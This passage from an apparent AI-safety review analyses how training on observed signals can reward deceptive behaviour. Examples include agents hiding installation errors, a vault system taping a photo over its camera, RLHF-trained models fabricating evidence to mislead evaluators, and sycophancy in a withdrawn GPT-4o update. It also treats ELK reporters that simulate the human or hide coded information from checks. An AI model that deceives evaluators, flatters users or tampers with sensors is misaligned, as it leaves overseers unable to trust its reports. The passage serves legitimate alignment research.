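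If the installation fails with errors hidden, the log shows only that the driver was installed, just as it would if the agent had stopped after the driver. If the rater thinks these two explanations are equally likely, she values the log at 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, whereas she values a log with a visible failure at −4. Hiding errors therefore has a J_obs of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, which is higher than the 3.5 for installing with errors visible. Installing with errors visible would score higher only if the rater were more than 5/6 sure that a log showing only the driver concealed a failure.

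The example of overjustification has a similar agent that installs Python and then NumPy, a Python library. By default, a successful NumPy installation adds nothing to the log, so it looks the same as not trying. The agent can use a verbose option that proves success, but the rater finds the long output annoying. With a success rate of one half and a penalty of 1 for the long output, RLHF never selects the quiet installation that the rater wants. It selects the verbose option if she thinks a silent log has less than a 0.3 chance of meaning success. Above 0.3, it selects an agent that skips NumPy and benefits from her optimism, which is deceptive inflation.

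Theorem 4.5 says that these failures are the only possibilities. If observations are deterministic and the policy that RLHF selects is worse than the best policy, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the fact that, for every policy,

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so both sides of the equation are larger for the selected policy. Its Ē⁺ must therefore be higher, its Ē⁻ lower, or both.

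The theorem doesn't cover how often RLHF selects a worse policy or how much worse that policy will be. A misled rater also doesn't always lead to a bad policy. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the selected policy is the best one although the rater overestimates it, and others in which it is suboptimal although the rater underestimates it. They also trained agents with a simulated rater in the two software examples. The level of rater trust at which the agents' behaviour switched matched the theory exactly in the CUDA example and in all but four settings of the other.

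### Why a suspicious rater doesn't protect the vault

In the CUDA example, enough suspicion solves the problem because an open installation and a hidden failure leave different logs. But in the vault, guarding the diamond and taping a photograph over the lens usually produce the same footage. Suppose a rater sees only the footage, thinks the system is equally likely to have guarded the diamond or taped the lens, and marks each clip with her probability that the diamond is safe. By Bayes' rule, that probability is 0.74 when the clip shows the diamond and 0.05 when it doesn't. The average mark for an action is then 0.74 times the chance that it leads to a clip showing the diamond, plus 0.05 times the chance that it doesn't.

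| Action | Chance the diamond is safe | Average mark, rater thinks taping 50% likely | Average mark, rater thinks taping 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Tape the photo over the lens | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

Suspicion lowers the marks for both guarding and taping, but taping still scores highest as long as the rater prefers footage with a diamond. She can only give one mark to footage with a diamond and another to footage without, and taping shows the diamond most often. If she were so suspicious that she preferred footage without one, doing nothing would score highest, because it shows the diamond least often. So marks based only on the footage can't make guarding the best action.

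Lang and colleagues give a more abstract version of this problem. In their example, the best action usually leads to a good outcome but sometimes fails visibly, while a worse action always leads to an outcome that looks the same as the good one. They show that no preferences the rater could give would make RLHF select the best action.

Taping is deceptive inflation because the rater's average overestimation is 0.37 for taping and less than 0.01 for guarding. Under the definition it also counts as overjustification, because the equally suspicious rater underestimates guarding by 0.24 on average and taping by only 0.13. She learns nothing from the photograph, but her suspicion penalizes a system that guards the diamond more heavily than one that tapes.

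### Modelling the rater's beliefs

If the designers know what the rater sees and believes, they can interpret her verdict as a judgment about the states she had in mind. In the vault example, they would know that she gave a mark of 0.74 because she thought there was a 74% chance that the diamond was there. If she cares only about whether the diamond is there, the two marks imply that she values a safe diamond at 1 and an empty vault at 0. A system trained on these values would score guarding at 0.9 and taping at 0.5. The feedback is the same, but the reward now depends on the state instead of the footage.

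This worked because of the assumption about what she cares about. The state also includes whether a photograph covers the lens. Suppose another rater with the same beliefs valued any outcome with a covered lens at 1, a diamond behind a clear lens at 0.45, and an empty vault behind a clear lens at −0.05. She would give the same marks, but she would value taping at 1 and guarding at only 0.40. It would be impossible to distinguish the two raters using more footage of the same kind.

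Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the set of changes to the return function that would leave all of the rater's choices unchanged. It equals ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where ker **B** contains the changes that average to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation, and im **Γ** contains the return functions that some reward on individual states could produce. Feedback determines the return function, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, exactly when the ambiguity contains only zero (Theorem 5.2).

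The ambiguity disappears in the NumPy example but remains in the CUDA example, because a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. The rater's choices therefore show only the average value she places on the two kinds of success. A reward function that gives an enormous reward for success with errors hidden would fit her choices just as well.

Lang and colleagues tested the corrected method on four settings of the two examples where standard RLHF had failed. It found the best policy in three, but in the fourth, a CUDA setting, the policy it selected still hid errors. One of the three successes was also a CUDA setting with remaining ambiguity, and they attribute it to luck. In another constructed example, a return function that fits the feedback leads to a worse policy than maximising J_obs, so correcting for the rater's beliefs can do harm.

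The method also requires the designers to know the rater's beliefs, which may differ from person to person. By Theorem 5.4, if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred returns. But people don't hold probabilities over every possible history of a complicated environment, so the beliefs the method needs may not exist.

Lang and Forré try to address this by assuming that people think in terms of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball" or "the proof is correct". In their model, each course of events has each feature to some degree, and its return is the sum of these degrees, each multiplied by how much the person values the feature. The rater's feedback is the same sum, calculated with the degrees she believes are present. This covers cases where she sees everything but still misjudges it, for example because she can't tell whether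 a proof is correct. In the robot hand example, designers who knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could attribute the evaluators' approval to grasping.

In this version, the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about the available observations span the combinations of features that can occur in the environment. Lang and Forré also show that the designers don't need an exact list of her features. A richer model can replace hers if it is free of ambiguity and "covers" hers, meaning that it can represent every return function and pattern of feedback compatible with her beliefs. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, assuming that a linear map can translate those representations into human features, but they haven't tested this.

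Some other options don't require a model of the rater. Designers can combine many quick judgments with a few slower ones made with full information, or let the rater question the system about the information it has. The second option works only if the system's answers reflect that information. If they instead reflect what the rater would conclude, the system is acting as a human simulator.

### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

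Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for the effect with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one fitted to judgments of similar arguments and one to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. For programming, they imitated a hurried human tester by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests.

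Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more when they were right. Approval rose after RLHF in all three settings, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The false positive rates below are the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only tasks the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

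| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators hadn't become careless, since in programming they spent slightly longer on the RLHF-trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540). The trained models produced fabricated evidence that evaluators found more convincing, and incorrect programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models were correct more often and misled people far less often.

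Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind this result, which had looked like direct evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to win approval instead of being right. They found that the reward models for the question task received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, not the passage, so they couldn't reward correctness except by guessing from the argument. The model being trained received only a short opening portion of the passage. A language model estimated that 86–88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In the replication with the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

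Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original setup it had stayed at about 50%. When they used the new model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

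The human evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong answers, and the replication does not contradict this, but whether ordinary RLHF was the cause is in doubt. The original setup is closer to the extreme case in the theory, where the rater's evidence gives almost no information about the outcome and training can reward only persuasion. Chandna and colleagues report that the original study's first author said the judges' limited access followed earlier work in which human judges couldn't read the whole story either. They reply that the judges in that work had other sources of information. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how far this happens when developers train on the judgments of paid annotators.

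### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Developers can also train on feedback from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

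Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

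OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. None of its release evaluations tested for sycophancy. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training, and a test that measures approval can't detect that a model has learned to get approval in the wrong way.

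OpenAI's update is better evidence of approval-seeking than the robot hand, because the developers added a signal of approval, the model became more agreeable, and users rated it well. It wasn't a controlled experiment, though. The update also changed the model's use of memory and fresh data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The failure also differs from the ones that Lang and colleagues analyse. A user who likes being flattered may see the whole response and have no false beliefs about it. Her rating may accurately reflect whether she liked the response, but the company didn't want the model to maximise that, and modelling her beliefs wouldn't correct the problem.

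### Measuring sycophancy

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, developed a way to measure sycophancy without knowing the right answer. They present the same content to a model with wording that pushes towards agreement and with wording that pushes against it, and measure how much the model's agreement changes. In the six models they tested, sycophancy increased as the wording expressed stronger commitment. Telling a model not to be sycophantic reduced the effect moderately and sometimes backfired. Having it consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero, and the model still responded to genuine evidence.

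This test shows that models adjust their answers to the user's wording, but not that they learned to do so from training on approval. In a 2026 *Nature* paper cited in *Pander Score* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Developers who never reward approval directly could therefore still end up with a sycophantic model. To attribute sycophancy to approval, an experiment would have to compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the approval signal.

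## The human simulator: a system that answers what a person would conclude

A rater who sees only the vault's footage can't tell whether the system guarded the diamond or taped a photograph of it in front of the camera, but the system that planned the taping may be able to. It predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond whatever happens to the real one, and it probably couldn't predict this correctly unless its world model represented the photograph in some form. The obvious fix is to ask the system whether the footage shows what is really in the vault. If the answer is no, the rater can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

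Christiano and colleagues use the name eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, for the general problem of getting a system to report what it has inferred about things the camera doesn't show. Their 2021 report explains how training a system to do this can fail. The system's answer is another signal, like the footage or a rating, and training may teach the system to give the answer a person would reach from the footage instead of the one its own inference supports.

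### Adding a reporter to the predictor

Christiano and colleagues divide the work of the predictor in their vault, the SmartVault, into two steps. The predictor first infers what is happening and then produces the video. They attach a reporter after the first step. The reporter takes the predictor's inferences and a question, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and answers in ordinary language.

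Designers need questions with known answers to train the reporter. People can't answer the most important questions, which concern episodes where they can't tell what happened. The designers could instead let a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and train the reporter on people's answers about those episodes. They would hope that it also answers honestly about harder ones. This hope has some basis, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

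Christiano and colleagues examine the hope by assuming that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by arrows in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the first part of the video, computes the probabilities of all the others, and reads off the second part of the video. If it predicts footage of a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, some of those probabilities must reflect the tampering.

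The person who labels the training data also reasons with a Bayes net, but a different one. She sees the actions and both parts of the video, infers the values of her own variables, and uses them to answer questions.

The report acknowledges that real neural networks are messier than this. But a training method meant to work whatever the predictor has learned should also work if the predictor is this simple.

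### Two reporters with the same training loss

The designers want the reporter to be the direct translator, which computes each of the person's variables from the predictor's variables. For example, the predictor might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. The person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks which of these values they fall under.

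The human simulator takes the actions and the video, including its predicted second part, from the predictor and ignores everything else the predictor has inferred. It then reproduces the person's reasoning from that footage and gives the answer she would give.

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, which here is the share of training questions on which its answer differs from the person's label. Let x be the true answer to a question and y the person's label.

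- The simulator reproduces the process that generated the labels, so it answers y every time and its loss is 0.
- The translator answers x, if the predictor has worked out the truth. Its loss is the share of questions where y and x differ.

If the person never makes a mistake, both losses are 0 and the data give no reason to prefer either reporter. Her mistakes can only favour the simulator. If she mislabels 3 questions out of 10,000, for example, the translator's loss is 0.0003 and the simulator's is still 0.

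The two reporters give different answers only when the truth differs from what a person would conclude:

| What happens in the vault | Is the diamond there? | Person's conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops a thief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond on camera | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a crooked photograph | No | No | No | No |
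| A thief takes it behind a perfect photograph | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The training data can include the situations in the first three rows, but including the last one would teach the reporter to give the wrong answer, because the person would label it "yes".

Whether the reporter is a translator or a human simulator can change which plan the system chooses. Suppose a plan scores 1 when the reporter answers that the diamond is there. With the translator, this is equivalent to the earlier objective on the diamond, so the system guards the diamond. With a simulator of a person who trusts the footage, it is equivalent to the objective on the camera reading, so the system tapes over the lens, as it would without a reporter.

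Christiano and colleagues regard labelling errors as the more manageable part of the problem. Designers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, train an AI critic to point out how labels might be wrong and discard the doubtful ones, or find and relabel the few examples that most push the reporter towards the simulator. But these measures only help if the learning process already favours the translator when the labels are perfect. In that case a small error rate is tolerable, whereas if the two reporters are tied, a few errors are enough to make training produce the simulator.

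### Labels from someone who knows more

Christiano and colleagues look for something that would break the tie by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which the method produces a bad reporter. The breaker has to show a clear failure, in which the predictor correctly predicts the effects of an event and the reporter answers that the event didn't happen. The situation doesn't have to be likely, because Christiano and colleagues want methods that keep working however capable the systems become. A method that works for today's systems might fail soon after they surpass people, leaving little time to replace it.

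One proposal is to get the labels from someone who knows what the observer can't see. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool another person who is watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. The observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A simulator of the observer gets this example wrong, while the translator gets it right.

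The breaker replies with a better simulator. It still reasons with human concepts but checks all hundred flaws, so it agrees with the operator's labels. If the system later uses an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows, the translator would report it, but the improved simulator would not. No human operator could have put such an attack into the training data.

The builder could next use AI assistants to teach people more about the world, so that the operator can stage more sophisticated attacks. Christiano and colleagues are willing to assume that the assistants are honest. But gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, may need less compute to find knowledge that is useful for prediction than any process needs to produce explanations people understand. For instance, a model that predicts how proteins fold might take much less compute to train than one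 that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Then, if teaching people used about as much compute as training the predictor, the predictor would still represent things that even well-assisted people don't understand, and a simulator of those people would miss attacks that rely on those things.

People could instead adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, but that model might have no variable that corresponds to a diamond (a later section covers this problem). Adding cameras would help people label more episodes, but the report argues against relying on them, for reasons covered in the general argument about signals.

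### Penalising the simulator

If both reporters fit the data, designers can add a loss term that penalizes some feature the simulator has and the translator lacks. Complexity looks like a promising feature to penalize, because the simulator has to contain the person's whole model of the world, while the translator only needs to know how each of her concepts appears in the predictor's model.

The length of the simulator depends only on the person's model of the world, while the length of the translator can grow with the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only the total number of live cells in large blocks and reason about objects that sit still, flicker or move. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes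 up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The simulator needs the rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, a complexity penalty favours the simulator. A real predictor may also need a model of people to predict what they will do, and the reporter might be able to reuse it.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. Some entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for sensitivity to what happens in the world. Two situations can produce identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and, in the other, a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. The translator gives different answers in the two situations while the simulator gives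 the same one, so rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state should favour the translator.

The counterexample is a simulator that uses this internal state as a random seed, a number that fixes the outcome of a random draw. It works out what probability a person would assign to each possibility after seeing the footage, then uses the seed to pick one. For example, the rater in the last section who was unsure whether the system had taped the lens gave a 74% probability that the diamond was safe when the footage showed a diamond. The reporter would answer "safe" for about 74% of the predictor's states and "stolen" for the rest. Its answers depend on the state and fit the footage, but have nothing to do with where the diamond is.

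To rule this out, other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter only if a second AI with limited computing power can use its answers, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. A scrambled seed would not help such an AI much. But a bad reporter could pass it information in code, through its choice of words or its answers to questions that people can't check. Designers could strip out variations in wording and require consistent answers. The Alignment Research Center replied that the footage would still leave some facts open, including whether tampering had happened, and a reporter could encode information in its answers about them. It gave prizes to these stronger versions because its reply depends on a further pessimistic assumption, that the encoding can be done efficiently.

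The post *ELK Proposal* suggests another training scheme, in which honest translation would help the system predict. The predictor would have to do part of its reasoning through a simulated person's Bayes net, so it would do better if it put accurate information into that net. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gave a counterexample in which the system works out what additional, imaginary cameras would show and feeds those images to the simulated person. In training, the images would be accurate and helpful. But if the imaginary cameras would also be fooled, the simulated person would believe that the diamond was safe even though the predictor had inferred that it was gone.

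None of these counterexamples shows that every penalty fails. Christiano and colleagues thought that limits on computation might give the translator a real advantage if reasoning through the training questions as a person would were hard enough, and they couldn't rule out a dataset that achieved this. Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable even in the worst case at perhaps 50%. ARC was more pessimistic about data in its contest rules, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, where it suspected that better data alone wouldn't be enough and that the loss would also have to depend on the model's internal structure.

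### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this suspicion in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the training environment with causal influence diagrams, the same kind used to identify the incentives to tamper.

In Friedl and colleagues' framework, a variable is latent for a particular agent at a particular decision. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and became observable for Johann Galle when he found it with a telescope in 1846. ELK concerns variables that are latent for the developers, because the developers' feedback can't depend directly on those variables. One example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. If nobody measures sunshine, the developers can ask about it but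 can't check the answer against it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training reward.

They treat an agent as something that responds to changes in its environment, and call it robustly capable if it has the best possible policy after every such change. Suppose the weather AI learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If its reward depends on the actual wind, a robustly capable agent stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

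They then distinguish two properties of an answer:

- An answer is truthful if it matches reality. If the question is about the variable Y, the answer y is truthful when Y = y.
- An answer is honest if it is the agent's own best guess. The answer y is honest when, given what the agent observes, no other value of Y has a higher probability in the agent's model of the world.

A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will occasionally report a wrong call. He is then honest but not truthful, because he lacked information. A referee who overrules a correct call because he sincerely but wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes is also honest but not truthful. He had the correct information but a wrong model of the linesmen.

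Theorem 4.1 shows that an agent's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones if its observations are enough to settle the question and it is capable enough, because its best guess is then always correct. The proof uses a result by Richens and Everitt that, under certain conditions, an agent close to full robust capability must have a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. Rewarding true answers is therefore a sensible way to reward honest ones, provided that someone can tell which answers are true.

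### What the impossibility theorems prove

The developers usually can't, so Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator to the diagram. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator. The human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is a person rather than another program.

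Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training, meaning that for some question, the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Suppose an engineer grades an agent's judgments about whether code is correct. If she makes random slips on a tenth of the programs, the agent does best by giving its honest judgment, which agrees with hers 90% of the time. But if she always overlooks one type of bug, the agent does best by calling programs with that bug correct. Every robustly capable agent will do this, so all of them are dishonest under the theorem.

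Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in another situation. The argument runs as follows:

1. Consider two goals, giving the answer most likely to be true and giving the answer the evaluator will believe.
2. In training the evaluator is always right, so the two goals recommend the same answers. Every policy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other.
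3. Outside training there is some question on which the evaluator is wrong, and there the two goals recommend different answers.
4. An agent that pursues the evaluator's approval is robustly capable throughout training, just like an honest one.
5. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may therefore produce the one that seeks the evaluator's approval.

The theorem shows that such a strategy may produce the simulator, but not that it probably will. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if it may output either, "for all the developers know". Even a learning algorithm that always produced honest agents would count as indifferent until the developers had grounds to believe that it did. The theorem therefore limits what developers can guarantee from perfect feedback, and doesn't predict what a given algorithm will learn.

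The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty, but the theorem proves this only for indifferent strategies. Training on behaviour alone could favour one of the agents if the network and learning algorithm tend towards simple solutions. The favoured agent could be the simulator, as the Game of Life example shows. The theorem leaves open whether real training favours honest answers, which is an empirical question.

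Developers could escape the theorem by showing that their learning process favors the honest agent. They could also use information from inside the model, such as the output of probes that try to read its beliefs from its activations, if that information separates the two agents. Training on every situation in which the evaluator might err would also remove the ambiguity, but it would require correct labels for the questions the evaluator gets wrong.

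Friedl and colleagues also simplify the problem in ways that may make it easier than the real one. They assume that the agent and the developers share the same variables, so every question refers to something in the agent's model, and they leave aside the problem of matching one model's variables to another's. Each question is only about the value of a variable, and the agent answers with its single best guess instead of a probability. Theorem 5.1, but not Theorem 5.2, also requires that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward. This condition fits the vault poorly, because the answers there help determine which plan the system carries out.

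### Training with a description of the evaluator

The theorems apply to feedback that doesn't separate honesty from pleasing the evaluator. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to make use of imperfect feedback by adding a plain-language description of the evaluator to each training example. At deployment, they described a better evaluator than any in the training data. They hoped the model would learn how its answers should depend on the evaluator, and would drop the evaluator's biases when the description no longer included them.

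In one experiment, a small language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. If the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for pointing this out and s for agreeing, where s measured how suggestible the evaluator was. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the model received a label describing the evaluator's suggestibility. At test time, the label described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all.

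In the other experiment, the researchers trained a different small model on political writing with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each example with its slant. They then asked the model for unbiased writing and used 1,350 pairs of prompts to test how evenly it treated requests from opposing sides.

As controls, they trained some models without labels and others with randomly shuffled labels. They also tested the original models with no further training:

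| Training | Even-handedness in political writing | False positives in arithmetic | Accuracy in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |
| Original model | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |

A false positive is a wrong sum that the model calls correct. Correct labels helped in both tasks, and the comparison with shuffled labels shows that the extra text alone didn't produce the improvement. But in the political task, the untrained model was the most even-handed, so the labels only limited the damage from biased training data. The untrained model also refused requests more often. The evaluator was a model closely related to the one that had written the training texts, so Harris and colleagues treat the results as only indicative.

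The arithmetic result varied widely between training runs. Six of the nine runs with correct labels learned to follow the label, and the other three stayed about as sycophantic as the original model. The generalisation was also modest. Whenever s was below 1, the model received more reward for correcting the user than for agreeing, so the training data already included evaluators who rewarded the truth. At test time the model only had to extend this behaviour to a stricter evaluator.

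The Alignment Research Center considered a similar idea in 2022. Suppose designers train a model on labels from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, tag each label with the evaluator's place in the series, and then use a tag far beyond the end of the series to ask for a more careful evaluator's answers. The model may have learned to predict the labels that each evaluator would give, and the data do not determine how it will respond to a tag that was not in the training data. If the designers leave out the tags, the model may learn to simulate an evaluator who is more careful than any in the data but still misses some tampering.

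The arithmetic experiment can't test undetectable tampering, because a person can check every sum. Such a test would need questions that the model can answer correctly but that even the evaluator in the description would get wrong, and the experimenters would need some other way to know the right answers.

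## The argument against objectives on signals, and the objections to it

Wireheading, sensor tampering, approval-seeking and the human simulator work differently, but researchers worry about them for much the same reason. The argument has five steps:

1. What designers want is a fact about the state of the world, and most of that state is unobserved.
2. A signal depends on the state only through a channel, and some bad states produce the same signal as good ones.
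3. A capable system can bring such bad states about.
4. Strong enough optimisation of the signal selects those states wherever they score higher than good ones.
5. So no objective on signals alone stays reliable as optimisation grows.

An objective is reliable in this sense if the plan that scores highest on it is also one the designers would accept.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave what may be the strongest statement of the argument in his 2022 list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to be lethal. In the nineteenth point, he wrote that nobody knows how to use loss functions, sensor inputs or rewards to direct a system at particular things in its environment, instead of at fairly simple functions of the inputs and rewards. His example is that nobody has a function of webcam images that guarantees that the world outside the picture is safe whenever the images look right. He regards this as a fact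 about the environment that holds for any optimiser, because a lethal situation could lie behind any image.

This last claim is hard to dispute, since an image records only a small part of the world, but it establishes only step 2. A dangerous world that produces the right images is no threat if the system can't bring it about, or if a safe world scores better. The claim that nobody can direct a system at things in its environment is about the methods of 2022. Yudkowsky also allows that a system might end up with goals about its environment by accident, as people partly have.

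The four failures fit the argument to different degrees:

| Failure | Signal | What happens to the channel | Why the bad case wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | Reward number | The system changes the mechanism that issues the number | It can set the maximum |
| Sensor tampering | Instrument reading | The system changes how the reading depends on the world | Faking the reading works more reliably than doing the task |
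| Approval-seeking | Rater's verdict | The system exploits gaps in what the rater sees or can check | The failure looks better to her than honest work |
| Human simulator | Reporter's answer | The reporter imitates what a person at the end of the channel would conclude | It ties with the honest reporter, and wins if the labels contain errors |

The human simulator fits the argument least well, because it only gives wrong answers about states that something else has brought about. The rest of the argument applies once a planner searches for plans that get a good answer from the reporter.

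These differences affect which remedies work. Protecting the program that computes the reward helps against wireheading but not against a rater's blind spots, and a better-informed rater does not stop a system that can write its own reward from doing so.

### What designers want

Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment is relevant to step 1. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He used it to argue against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good. If people would refuse to enter a machine that offered them more pleasure than real life, they must want something besides pleasant experiences. Similarly, someone who wouldn't accept a permanent picture of her diamond in place of the diamond wants more than a good camera reading.

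Critics doubt that the refusal shows this, because entering the machine means giving up one's present life, and people tend to prefer what they already have. The critics ask whether you would leave your friends and your work for a reality you had never seen if you learned that you had been in the machine all along. Someone who would neither enter nor leave may prefer to keep things as they are, in which case her refusal to enter is weak evidence of how much she values reality. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

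Step 1 doesn't depend on the outcome of this debate. Even a strict hedonist who builds an AI to make other people happy wants them to feel happy, and she can't observe their feelings. She can observe only signs such as smiles and reports, which a capable system might produce without the feeling. The critics' point matters only if the designer's own experience is the goal, as when someone just wants to see a diamond on a screen and would lose nothing if the system taped a photograph of one over the camera lens.

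There are also tasks in which the signal settles whether the system has succeeded. In Go, a program can use the rules to work out who has won. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 37th move in a game between the program AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players took AlphaGo's move for a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. Training could reward the move correctly without anyone understanding it, because the reward in Go is exactly what the designers want. But few tasks outside games are like this.

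### Sealing the sensors or adding more of them

One objection to steps 2 and 3 is that engineers could build a channel that the system can't corrupt, for example by putting the camera and its wiring out of the system's reach. This can work if the whole task takes place inside a protected program, as in a game of chess where the player has no access to the code that records the result. But even if the vault's camera is sealed, the system can still put a fake diamond on the pedestal, and the camera will show it.

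A human rater is harder to isolate from the system, because she has to look at its output to judge it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, also doubt that designers can always keep sufficiently general agents away from the physical machinery that produces their rewards.

Designers can instead add sensors. Suppose the vault's score is 1 only if every camera shows a diamond, and that a photograph fools each camera with probability 0.99, independently of the others. Covering all n cameras then scores 0.99ⁿ, while guarding the diamond scores 0.90. Covering the cameras is slightly better than guarding when there are ten (0.904), but slightly worse when there are eleven (0.895). If the system improves until each photograph works with probability 0.999, the designers need 106 cameras to make guarding better. And if it finds one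 trick that fools every camera, like the fake diamond, extra cameras don't help.

Christiano and colleagues think that many independent sensors are worth having, but they give two reasons not to rely on them. First, the sensors may fail against sophisticated systems carrying out complex plans, and whether they work is at best an empirical matter. Second, needing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI would be a dangerous and unstable situation. They would rather avoid a world in which powerful systems search for ways to fool people.

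The first reason matters less for an engineer who only has to secure one system for a few years, because she can estimate what that system can do and add sensors accordingly. The second reason still applies to her, because more sensors make successful deception harder but don't remove the reward for it.

### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

Uesato and colleagues try to remove the reward for tampering with feedback while leaving tampering possible. They start from a procedure in which the agent describes an action to a human supervisor, who scores it before the agent acts. If the action corrupts the feedback, the agent has already received an uncorrupted score for it.

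Decoupled approval is a proposed alternative to waiting for a person before every action, which is impractical. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor for feedback on the other, called the query. It learns only from that feedback.

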